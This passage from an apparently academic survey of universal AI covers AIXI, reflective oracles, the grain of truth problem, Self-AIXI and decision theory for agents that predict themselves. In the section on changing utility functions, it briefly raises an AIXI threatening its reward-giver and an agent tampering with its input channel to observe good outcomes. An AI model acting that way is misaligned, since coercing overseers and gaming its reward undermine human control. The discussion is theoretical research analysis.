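This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's result. If both priors contained a grain of truth, both players would learn to predict, so at least one prior in Foster and Young's games must lack it. Researchers later used idealised devices called reflective oracles to find a much larger class of policies that has the grain of truth property. "AIXI in a world that contains other AIXI agents" explains how this fits with the impossibility results.

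## AIXI in a world that contains other AIXI agents

Nachbar's players fail to predict each other because their priors leave out what the other player actually does. One remedy is a prior that covers everything a computer program could do. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has such a prior over whole environments, including any other agents in them. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, however, Hutter (2012) still listed interaction between AIXI agents as largely unexplored.

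### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI lives for *m* cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ. It chooses its action by the formula

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

Each maximum runs over the possible choices for one of AIXI's remaining actions, and the sum after it runs over the percepts that could follow. The last sum runs over every program *q* that outputs the percepts *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ when given the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits.

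The programs are AIXI's hypotheses about its environment. The weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), called the *universal prior*, halves with every extra bit of program length. AIXI learns by dropping programs whose output disagrees with what it has seen. Random environments need no special treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

Each program in the formula predicts rewards along with observations. The formula contains no reward function, so AIXI has to learn what earns reward the same way it learns everything else.

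Suppose AIXI sells fruit to one buyer. It has only ever offered apples, and the buyer has paid 2 each time. Two programs fit this history. In the first, 10 bits long, the buyer pays 2 for apples and refuses pears. In the second, 11 bits long, he pays 2 for apples and 5 for pears. (Real programs would be far longer.) Their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. With one sale left, pears are worth 5/3 on average, so AIXI offers apples. With two sales left, offering apples twice earns 4. If AIXI offers pears first and the buyer accepts, it can offer them again and earn 10 in total. If he refuses, it can go back to apples and earn 2. The average is 4.67, so it offers pears first. Alternating between maximising and averaging gives AIXI a reason to experiment, without any separate rule for exploration.

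*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment.

### Why AIXI cannot model an equal

No program can compute exactly what AIXI does, because the last sum in its formula covers every program with a given output. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and no general method can identify them all. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not computable, so none of the first AIXI's hypotheses describes it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. One AIXI might still predict another fairly well, but the theorems that guarantee learning do not apply.

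Giving the agents more computing power does not solve the problem. Suppose each can consult a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2016) explains that a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program but not a program that has a halting oracle itself, because that program could look up the prediction and do the opposite. A more powerful oracle has the same problem with the programs that use it. Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes the same pattern for pure prediction: for each more powerful class of hypotheses of this kind, computing the best predictor's forecasts takes more power than the class has.

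### An oracle for programs that use the same oracle

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way out that relies on random answers. Their *reflective oracle* takes a program *M* and a number *p*, and answers the question "Does *M* output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" It follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
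- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

*M* can query the same oracle while it runs, even about itself. For example, a program can query whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no.
2. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes.
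3. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the third rule allows the random answer.

No other probability works. If the oracle answered yes 30% of the time, for example, the program would output 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. If the program instead asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.7, the only consistent oracle answers yes 30% of the time.

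A program can use the oracle to estimate a probability to any precision. Each question with a new *p* halves the range of possible values, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth. But a single yes looks the same whether the answer was forced or random, so the program can never confirm that the probability is exactly 0.5, and this prevents the contradiction.

The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle answers as if the program output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Every program therefore gives a complete set of forecasts, which a universal prior needs because it includes many programs that never finish.

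Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, using a fixed-point theorem like those used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. They then showed how players can use a reflective oracle to choose their moves.

Suppose Ana and Ben play one round of matching pennies. Ana wins 1 if the coins match, Ben wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. Each knows the other's program, including the payoffs in it. Ana writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

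(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

This is above 0.5 exactly when heads is better for her, so she asks the oracle whether it is and plays heads if the answer is yes. Ben does the same with his own payoffs. If the oracle always answered yes to Ana, its answer to Ben would have to make him play tails, but then tails would be better for Ana too. The same kind of contradiction rules out every other answer given with certainty. The only consistent oracle answers both of them at random, with equal probabilities, so they play the game's only Nash equilibrium.

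Players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. Neither player needs a special method for handling opponents, because each player's program queries the oracle about a world that includes the other player.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Ana and Ben knew each other's programs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, considered players who have to learn what the others do. Their solution uses all the policies that programs can follow with the help of one particular reflective oracle. This includes every policy that an ordinary program can follow. The class also contains its own best responses, for three reasons:

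1. **Prediction.** A player can estimate the probabilities in any of these policies by asking the oracle about the program behind it.
2. **A prior over the whole class.** A program can combine the forecasts of all the others, giving each a positive weight. Since it needs only the oracle to do this, its own forecasts also belong to the class.
3. **Choice.** A player can estimate the value of each action under this prior and ask the oracle which is higher. The oracle is essential when two values are equal. A program that kept calculating more decimal places would never discover the tie and might never act, whereas the oracle picks an action at random.

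The prior therefore gives positive probability to Bayesian players who hold the same kind of prior, which solves the grain of truth problem for a very large class. It also makes possible a *reflective AIXI* that includes copies of itself among its hypotheses.

The universal prior limits how long learning can take. Against a deterministic opponent whose program is 1,000 bits long, there are at most 1,000 rounds in which the player gives the opponent's actual next move a probability of one half or less. The reasoning is the same as for the prior of 0.01 in "Two Bayesian players who must predict each other".

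A predictor with a reflective oracle, such as Kusum's, can also learn a rule that covers only some of an opponent's moves. Suppose Ben repeats his previous move in every even round, but his moves in odd rounds follow no pattern that a program could produce. Kusum's predictor learns the simple rule for even rounds, which the universal prior in its standard form can fail to learn.

### When the players know the game

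Wyeth and colleagues give the full proof that play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium in repeated games where each player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' moves. They apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to players that use priors over the reflective class and play best responses. Leike and colleagues had stated this result but thought that the players also had to know that the others were Bayesian, which Wyeth and colleagues show is unnecessary.

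In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round will eventually choose heads about half the time. A Bayesian player never has to randomise, but here the oracle answers at random when the two moves have equal expected value. Early in the game, though, the players have no particular reason to play the equilibrium. If Ben has mostly played heads, Ana may sensibly play heads to match him.

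### When they do not know the game

Now suppose Ana and Ben see only their own actions and rewards, and do not know they are playing matching pennies or that anyone else is involved. Leike and colleagues describe how two Bayesian players could get stuck. Ana repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Ben always plays heads, so Ana wins two thirds of the rounds and Ben wins one third. Neither tries another sequence, although Ana could win every round by always playing heads, and Ben could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

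They could both have a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a high probability to disaster if the player departs from a particular routine. Suppose Ben thinks that playing tails has a 0.9 probability of leading to zero reward forever and a 0.1 probability of letting him win every round. He then expects tails to earn him 0.1 per round on average, less than the 1/3 he earns now, so he keeps playing heads and never finds out that he is wrong. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives the general theorem: if the expected future reward from a computable policy always stays above some fixed amount, there is a universal prior under which following that policy is the only optimal choice. Such priors exist because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a suitable language can make almost any chosen hypothesis short.

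Ben's prior contains a grain of truth, since it gives positive probability to his real environment. He also predicts his rewards correctly as long as he plays heads. If he knew the rules of matching pennies, he could rule out the disaster, because a player who flips a fair coin wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does.

A player can avoid getting stuck by using *Thompson sampling*. The player picks one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. Each time, Ben would have a 0.1 probability of picking the hypothesis that he can win every round, so he would have an 88% chance of trying tails within 20 picks. Once he had tried tails and survived, he could drop the disaster hypothesis.

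The player has to follow each hypothesis long enough to benefit from plans whose rewards come late. For example, if each round's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's, the next seven rounds carry just over half the total weight of all future rewards. The theory requires the player to follow each new hypothesis long enough to cover a larger share of that weight than it did with the last one.

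Leike and colleagues proved that if all players use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. This holds in any computable game, even one that never repeats, and the players do not need to know that other players exist. A player may still be wrong about how others would respond to moves it no longer makes.

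The guarantee is less reassuring if the disaster is real. A Thompson sampler will probably cause it eventually and still be successful by the theorem's standard, which compares the player's policy with the best one available from its current position. After a permanent disaster every policy earns zero, so all of them are optimal. A cautious Bayesian player would have been right to stay with its routine.

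### How this fits with the impossibility theorems

The reflective class does not meet Nachbar's diversity condition, because it contains a randomising policy but no similar deterministic one. Suppose we number all the programs, and in round *t* Ben queries the oracle for the move that program *t* is more likely to make, then plays the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class has a number. If one is number 500, Ben is certain to play differently from it in round 500. So no deterministic policy in the class always plays moves that Ben might make.

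Nachbar's evil-twin argument fails here because the deterministic policy it requires and that policy's twin can both be outside the set of policies the players consider possible.

Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost every set of payoffs drawn from a continuous range. Almost every number in such a range has digits that no program could produce, even with an oracle, so a player with such a payoff could not calculate its best response. The payoffs that programs can use, including all those stored in a computer, are so rare in the range that a theorem about almost every draw does not cover them. The theorem therefore does not rule out success for artificial agents.

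The players still need exact ties to randomise, and Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can produce them. The oracle completes the forecasts of programs that never finish, and the way it completes them can shift a player's overall forecast enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

### Where the other player's utility function went

Ana knew Ben's program, which contained his payoffs. If he had started to prefer matching coins, she would have asked the oracle about a different program, and the answer could have changed at once. Learning players don't have this information. In known games, their priors range over the other players' policies. In unknown games, their priors can range over whole environments, which, as Wyeth and colleagues note, need not separate an opponent from the rest of the world. None of these hypotheses has to include a utility function for the opponent.

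A defender of this approach can reply that the model of the opponent will often contain a utility function anyway, because a program with a goal may be the shortest description of what the opponent does. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give the example of the neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo. Describing the network mechanically means listing a large number of apparently arbitrary weights, but its goal is just to win at Go. They also point out that the universal prior already contains an "interpreter" for agents, a program that turns any goal into behaviour. Describing an agent as an input-output device therefore never takes much more space than the interpreter plus the goal.

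Suppose a walker on an 11-by-11 grid always steps towards a red balloon. The walker and the balloon can be in 14,641 combinations of positions. A table that lists one of four moves for each combination takes about 29,000 bits, while a planner with the goal "red balloon" might take 500. All the possible tables together start with much more weight than this one planner, but each step from a new combination rules out three quarters of those remaining. After about 250 such steps, the planner outweighs the tables that are left, so AIXI can predict the walker in positions it has never seen.

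The planner also makes a change of goal easier to learn. The hypothesis "red balloon until step 300, then blue" takes only a few more bits to describe than "red balloon", since it uses the same planner. It was already in the prior, so AIXI could switch to it soon after the walker changed direction. Orseau and colleagues build such changes into one of their models, in which the walker switches goals at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1).

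This defence works best for capable agents with simple goals. A thermostat's behaviour is about as easy to describe with a rule ("if it is too cold, start heating") as with a goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The laws of physics describe a falling stone better than a goal does, because the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why the stone follows a parabola.

Even if a goal is hidden in the most probable programs, nothing identifies it. One program may store a buyer's taste for pears as a single number, another may spread it over many instructions, and a third may just list what he buys. AIXI adds up their predictions without comparing their parts. To get a probability for each goal, Orseau and colleagues had to build a separate mixture in which each hypothesis combined a utility function with the same planner. They could then compare this mixture with one made of simple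 input-output rules to calculate the probability that a walker was an agent.

AIXI can calculate what would happen if it offered the buyer pears, because its own actions are inputs to every program. It can also predict what he would do after announcing that he no longer liked pears, because it could observe the announcement. But it cannot calculate what he would do if he disliked pears and had given no sign of it. That would require finding his taste in each program, changing it, and running the program again.

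The defender can reply that AIXI doesn't need the answer, because its decisions depend only on what it might observe. This is a good reply for an agent that cares only about its own rewards. But an engineer who wants to check what the agent thinks the buyer wants, or to build an agent that satisfies the buyer's wants instead of collecting payments, would need to recover the buyer's utility function explicitly. A preference for short programs may not be enough to do so (see "Inferring a utility function with a simplicity prior").

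### One oracle for everyone, and no usable algorithm

All the players have to use the same reflective oracle, although many exist. Suppose two cyclists approach each other and want to take different lanes. One oracle leads the first cyclist to the left lane and the second to the right, and another does the reverse. If each cyclist uses a different oracle, both may choose the left lane, each certain that the other will choose the right. Nachbar's theorem suggested that something has to coordinate the players' priors before the game, and here the shared oracle does so.

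Wyeth and colleagues say the assumption of a shared oracle is critical but hard to justify for people. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of the same culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is also easier to accept for an agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment (see "Universal agents that predict their own future actions").

The other limitation is computation. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce answers that converge to the right one, but with no way to compute how close the current answer is. Their program lists all possible questions and, at stage *k*, looks for a table of answers to the first *k*. Each answer is rounded to a multiple of 2^(−*k*), and the table must not break the oracle's rules when the programs in those questions run for *k*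 steps. If the program cannot extend a table to the next stage, it goes back and tries another. At stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible tables.

The best policies in the reflective class are also limit-computable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that this is a stronger result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI, which may be harder to compute unless its actions only need to be approximately optimal. They still consider reflective AIXI's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

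Researchers have built working approximations of the original AIXI. One that Hutter describes, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules. To make the calculation possible, it replaces the set of all programs with models that predict the next percept from a limited number of recent symbols. These models cannot represent a general planner with a goal, so the defence that compression will find the opponent's utility function does not apply to this approximation. It has to learn a poker opponent's habits from the recent history of play instead.

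## Universal agents that predict their own future actions

AIXI never predicts its own actions. When it considers offering the buyer pears today, it assumes that it will choose the best action tomorrow, and it works out that action as part of its plan. This assumption is reasonable only if the agent will still have the same aims and full control over its actions tomorrow. Otherwise it has to predict its future self much as it would predict someone else, either by extrapolating from past actions or by deriving future actions from the utility function it expects to have.

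### Utility functions that change

If Bob rewards AIXI by pressing a button, a capable AIXI might get more reward by threatening him than by helping him. *Universal agents and utility functions* (Heinisch, 2012) therefore replaces the reward with a utility function that scores whole histories of actions and observations. Designers then have to specify in advance what they want, which is harder than pressing a button. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) points out that an agent that cares only about its input would tamper with its input channel to observe good things instead of causing them. Heinisch's function has the same weakness if it scores only what the agent does and observes.

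An agent on a real machine stores its utility function in memory, where an accident, a programmer or the agent itself could overwrite it. Heinisch compares three agents that may know such a change is coming:

- **Agent 1** judges the whole future by its present function and acts as if it will keep that function.
- **Agent 2** judges each future moment by the function it will have at that moment.
- **Agent 3** judges everything by the function it will have at the end.

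The *Simpleton's Gambit*, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described in 2011, distinguishes them. Someone offers the agent maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same action. Suppose the agent tends a garden for ten days, scores each day from 0 to 10, and expects to score 6 a day. Accepting would take up most of today and reduce today's score to 2. From tomorrow the agent would only rake one flower bed, and its new utility function would give every day a 10.

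Agent 2 compares 60 points for refusing with 92 for accepting (2 + 9 × 10), so it accepts. Agent 3 also accepts, because its final function would give all ten days a 10. Agent 1 refuses only because it would lose four points today. If accepting took no time, Agent 1 would be indifferent, because it expects to go on gardening well either way.

A commenter on Heinisch's post proposed a fourth agent, which uses its future utility function to predict what it will do but its present one to judge the results. It predicts nine days of raking. If each of those days is worth 1 under its present function, accepting is worth 2 + 9 × 1 = 11 and refusing is worth 60, so it refuses.

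Another commenter's example shows how this agent plans around a change it cannot prevent. An agent makes two moves, sending A or B each time, and a program rewrites the agent's utility function between them.

| Moves | Present utility | Utility after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 sends A, expecting to send A again, but after the rewrite it prefers B, and the result is worth −1 by its original standards. The fourth agent foresees the rewrite and predicts that it will send B second whatever it does now, so it sends B first and gets 1. If the rewrite were only a possibility, it would send A first as long as the probability of a rewrite was below 9/11.

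The commenter who proposed the fourth agent compared it to several agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game with each other. The agent uses an intentional model of its later self, as Iris does of Jon in the tiger game. But its chain of predictions ends, because its selves move one after another and there is a last move.

Heinisch liked the proposal but noted that it was no longer really AIXI. She also doubted that AIXI could predict its own actions, because none of its hypotheses contains AIXI itself. At best, it might learn from long experience that its environment contains something like a simplified copy of itself.

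### Learning one's own policy

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced *Self-AIXI* in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). The agent predicts its future actions by extrapolating from its past ones. The idea came from game programs such as AlphaZero, which search for good moves and train a neural network to predict the moves that the search finds, so that later searches need less work. Self-AIXI goes further, replacing nearly all planning with prediction.

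It keeps two Bayesian mixtures. One, ξ, covers possible environments, as in AIXI. The other, ζ, covers policies that the agent itself might be following. After taking action *a* following history *h*, the agent updates the weight ω of each policy π:

new ω(π) = old ω(π) × π(*a* | *h*) / ζ(*a* | *h*)

A policy gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the mixture did. To choose an action, Self-AIXI calculates

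*Q*(*h*, *a*) = expected discounted reward if it takes *a* now and ζ chooses every later action

and takes the action with the highest *Q*. It optimises only the present step and predicts the rest.

Suppose an agent can plant a bulb each week for a reward of −1. If it waters the bulb the next day, it receives a reward of 5, and otherwise the bulb dies. Its self-model gives even odds to two policies that plant equally often, one that always waters and one that waters half the time. The agent therefore expects to water with probability 0.75 and values planting at 5 × 0.75 − 1 = 2.75. The next day, watering is clearly better, so it waters. The odds for "always waters" rise to 2 to 1, and planting is now worth 3.17. After a second watering, it is worth 3.5. The value approaches 4, which AIXI would have calculated at the start by assuming it would water.

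Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. As the self-model learns to predict the agent's actions, the agent can gain less by departing from those predictions for a single step. They then show that a policy that no single-step change can improve is close to the best policy overall. In experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

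The self-model contains policies, each of which gives probabilities for actions, but it has no separate entry for what the agent wants. If the class of policies is large enough, some will be planners that contain a utility function, but nothing identifies them as planners, just as nothing identifies the buyer's tastes in AIXI's hypotheses. Catt and colleagues suggest that keeping the self-model separate from the environment model makes the agent easier to interpret. An engineer could read the agent's expected actions from the self-model, but not its reasons for them.

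The difference matters when the agent's goal changes. Suppose Self-AIXI judged outcomes by a stored utility function and had played the A/B game a hundred times without a rewrite, sending A twice each time. If rewrites then began, and the self-model predicted the second move only by counting past ones, the agent would keep sending A first for more than 450 games before it expected B strongly enough to change its first move. A universal mixture could learn much faster, for example from a warning before each rewrite, but it would still need some experience of rewrites. The fourth agent in Heinisch's discussion gets the first game with a rewrite right, provided someone tells it the new utility function.

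### An agent that does not trust itself

The convergence proof requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be one of the policies in its self-model. This is the grain of truth problem, except that the agent is modelling itself. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a class that meets the requirement. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the class of policies that programs can follow with a reflective oracle does. It contains Self-AIXI's policy for much the same reasons that it contains best responses to its own members. If the environments use the same oracle, the convergence result covers every environment in the matching class. Wyeth and colleagues also corrected the formula for *Q* so that the agent counts the action it is considering as evidence about which policy it follows.

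The proof's other condition, which Catt and colleagues call being *sensible off-policy*, is harder to justify. It limits the agent's shortfall, which is how much worse the agent does than the best policy. On average, the largest shortfall that any next action could lead to must not be much greater than the shortfall after the actions the agent actually takes. If a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, the largest shortfall can be at most about 1.11 times the shortfall after the agent's own actions. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds outside exotic cases.

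Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the condition practically assumes the conclusion, and gives a case where it can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives only a 0.3 probability that it would swim, jumping in has an expected value of 0.3, so it stays. If it did jump, it would compare 1 with 0 and swim, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

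Nora made the same mistake about Omar when she never tried selling coffee, but here the agent is wrong about itself. Knowing its own utility function would correct the error. An agent that expects to keep preferring life to drowning can work out that it would swim, even if it has never been in the water. AIXI assumes that it would swim because it plans the whole crossing before it jumps.

Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removes the condition by making Self-AIXI act at random some of the time. If it does so on 10% of steps and has two actions, each action always has a probability of at least 0.05, and any series of three actions has a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. Because every such series keeps occurring, the self-model's errors about it must shrink. The paper proves that this agent eventually performs within a small margin of the best possible, and that the margin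 is smaller when random actions are less frequent. On the island, the agent would almost certainly jump within a hundred days. It might then sink by accident, but neither this theorem nor the one for Thompson sampling would count that as a failure.

Kim and Lee mainly study AIQI, a universal agent that models neither its environment nor its own policy. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. These totals depend on what it will do later, so it is still predicting its own behaviour. It faces the same grain of truth problem, because its hypotheses have to include the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on its predictions. Reflective oracles solve this problem too. AIXI avoids it when acting alone, because it plans its actions instead of predicting them.

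AIQI's predictions combine what the environment does, what the agent will do and how much reward results. If it learns from a record of someone else's behaviour, it may predict the rewards that would follow if that person kept choosing the actions. Kim and Lee prove that it can then fail in settings where AIXI succeeds. It can't replace the other person's future actions with its own, because it doesn't represent either set of actions separately.

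### One distribution for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI still uses separate mixtures for itself and its environment. A more direct way to model an agent as part of its world is to use a single universal prior over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, *joint AIXI*. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent can learn about the world from its own actions. But as in a world with a second AIXI, the true history may not fit any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

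Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns almost the simplest possible environment, where each percept is a copy of the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the joint prior's probability for the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by more than some fixed amount, however long the history. These sequences are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

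The positive result depends on rescaling the universal prior's predictions so that their probabilities sum to 1. The prior leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. For example, it might give a percept of 0 a probability of 0.6 and a percept of 1 a probability of 0.2, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Rescaling changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. If the predictor rescales at every step, it eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with random effects.

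With a reflective oracle, it extends to many of them. Kusum's proof uses a hybrid hypothesis, which applies a rule such as "percepts copy actions" wherever the rule makes a prediction and uses the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The oracle allows the predictor to include this hybrid among its hypotheses, so the predictor cannot do much worse than the hybrid. The same method works for looser rules. If percepts copy actions at least 90% of the time, the predictor's probability for a copy approaches the range from 0.9 to 1, regardless of who chooses the actions.

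### Choosing by what usually follows

Wyeth combines the joint prior, the reflective oracle and Self-AIXI's one-step choice in a single agent, *self-reflective AIXI*. For each available action, the agent estimates its expected reward given its history and the fact that it takes that action, then picks the action with the highest estimate. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world (see "Identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma: embedded universal agents"). The agent also predicts its later actions, so it can learn that it won't always control them.

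Suppose a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in one room can flip bits in its memory. It earns 10 for cleaning the room but loses 20 if a flipped bit makes it smash the equipment. It has smashed equipment on eight of its ten visits. AIXI has learned that cleaning earns 10 and smashing loses 20, so it enters again, planning to clean. Self-reflective AIXI expects to smash equipment with probability 0.8. It values another visit at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14, so it stays out.

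This agent can doubt itself, which also exposes it to the island problem. Wyeth therefore proposed an assumption called *self-trust*, meant to let the agent perform as well as AIXI when nothing interferes with its actions. Under self-trust, the agent gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it is in the true environment and will keep choosing by its own rule. Wyeth stated a theorem that, for a small enough δ, such an agent is nearly optimal in a deterministic environment.

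Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions that it does not expect to take. In the island example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own rule, and this rule is to stay. That hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so it is ruled out when the agent considers what would happen if it jumped. The agent's prediction then depends entirely on the hypotheses that make up the other 1% of its beliefs. If those predict that it would sink, it stays, just as the trusted hypothesis predicted. Wyeth thinks that specially chosen oracles might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

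An agent that uses one prior for everything differs little from one that uses separate priors for itself and its environment. Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, the probabilities the two designs assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is separate.

Wyeth leaves open what happens if such an agent reads its own source code. It should become almost certain of its next action, so to judge the alternatives it would have to imagine taking actions it considers nearly impossible. It can still do the calculation, because the prior gives every finite history a nonzero probability.

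### A trade that depends on being predictable

Self-prediction also matters when another agent bases its choice on a prediction of what one will do. In the *precommitment game*, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will drop its cargo for Rob if it can confirm that Rob is about to drop his. It cannot simulate Rob's large program, so it checks only the first eight registers of his memory. Because Omega would rather miss a good trade than let Rob cheat, it requires these registers to hold a short, simple program that will drop the cargo and do nothing else in that step.

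A small hand-written program wins the $100. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the running time and length of the programs it considers, never does, however long it trains. AIXItl controls what goes into Rob's output register but cannot change the registers that hold its own program, so although it may be willing to trade, it cannot show this in the form Omega requires.

Critics raised several objections to the example:

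- **The game is unfair.** Anyone can design a game that punishes a particular program. The defenders of the example replied that it doesn't single out AIXItl, since any agent that can install the short program can win.
- **AIXItl could run on a virtual machine.** Each of its outputs would be a new program for Rob, which would run and then restore AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could then install the program that Omega wants to see. It still would not know that the backup existed or that losing it would be fatal, and a stricter Omega could forbid the backup.
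- **Control over one's own program is dangerous for a beginner.** An agent that could overwrite itself would probably break itself before learning how to do so safely. The hand-written program wins because its author already knew the rules.
- **AIXI can learn about its body.** Its hypotheses include worlds containing a machine that behaves almost exactly as it does. However, it would still plan as if it could go on choosing actions after someone destroyed that machine.

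In a related game, Omega does not read any code, and Rob and Omega get 2 each if both cooperate. Rob can exploit a cooperative Omega to get 3 and leave it with 0, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which heats up his processor. If Omega defects, both get 1. A cautious Omega defects when it detects the heat. AIXItl always computes heavily, so in Rob's place it gets 1 even if it never meant to exploit Omega. Wyeth is unconvinced by a similar example, in which a box of prizes destroys itself if it detects too much heat. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations it runs, it will learn that heavy computation destroys the prizes. If it does not control them, the game requires it to change something it cannot change.

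To win the precommitment game, Rob would need both the ability to predict his own actions and an action that installs the short program. He could then learn that he always drops his cargo after installing it, whereas AIXI would plan as if it could still decide to keep the $1 after installing it.

Omega has a policy-only model of Rob, consisting of a short program that Omega can read in full. The model contains nothing about what Rob wants, so Rob can pass the check without having any goals, as long as the right program is in his registers. If his program is too long to read, he fails even if he sincerely wants to trade.

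## Identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma: embedded universal agents

Omega had to read Rob's program to predict him. An agent that meets an exact copy of itself has an easier task, because the copy will make the same decision it does. Meulemans and colleagues' theory of Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, published in November 2025, describes universal agents that can use this fact. These agents hold beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. Each action is therefore evidence about which universe the agent lives in, and so about the other agents there.

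### Two copies, one round

Row and Column run the same program and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. As in "What it means to model another agent", each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Neither cares about the other's payoff.

Two theories of rational choice differ on what Row should do. *Evidential decision theory* rates an action by how well Row would expect things to go if it learned it had taken that action. *Causal decision theory* rates an action by its effects, holding fixed whatever the action cannot influence. Row cannot influence Column's move, because the two choose at the same time without communicating.

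Suppose Row thinks that Column's move will match its own with probability *p*, whichever move it makes. By the evidential rule,

value of cooperating = 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

value of defecting = 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. An exact copy always makes the same choice, so cooperating with one is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

Under the causal rule, Row treats Column's probability of cooperating as a fixed value *q*. Row's expected payoff is 3*q* if it cooperates and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* if it defects, which is always higher. Row therefore defects at any *p*, even if it knows that Column is an exact copy. Two copies that use the causal rule get 1 each, while two that use the evidential rule get 3 each.

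### How an action becomes evidence

Suppose Row considers four universes possible.

| Row's move | Column's move | Prior probability | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 0.4 | 3 |
| cooperate | defect | 0.1 | 0 |
| defect | cooperate | 0.1 | 5 |
| defect | defect | 0.4 | 1 |

To evaluate cooperating, Row drops the two universes in which it defects and rescales the probabilities of the others. Column then cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so cooperating is worth 2.4. To evaluate defecting, Row drops the two universes in which it cooperates. Column then defects with probability 0.8, so defecting is worth 1.8, and Row therefore cooperates.

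A causal reasoner with the same beliefs would update them on its observations but not on the action it is considering. It would give Column a 0.5 probability of cooperating whichever action it considers, value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, and defect.

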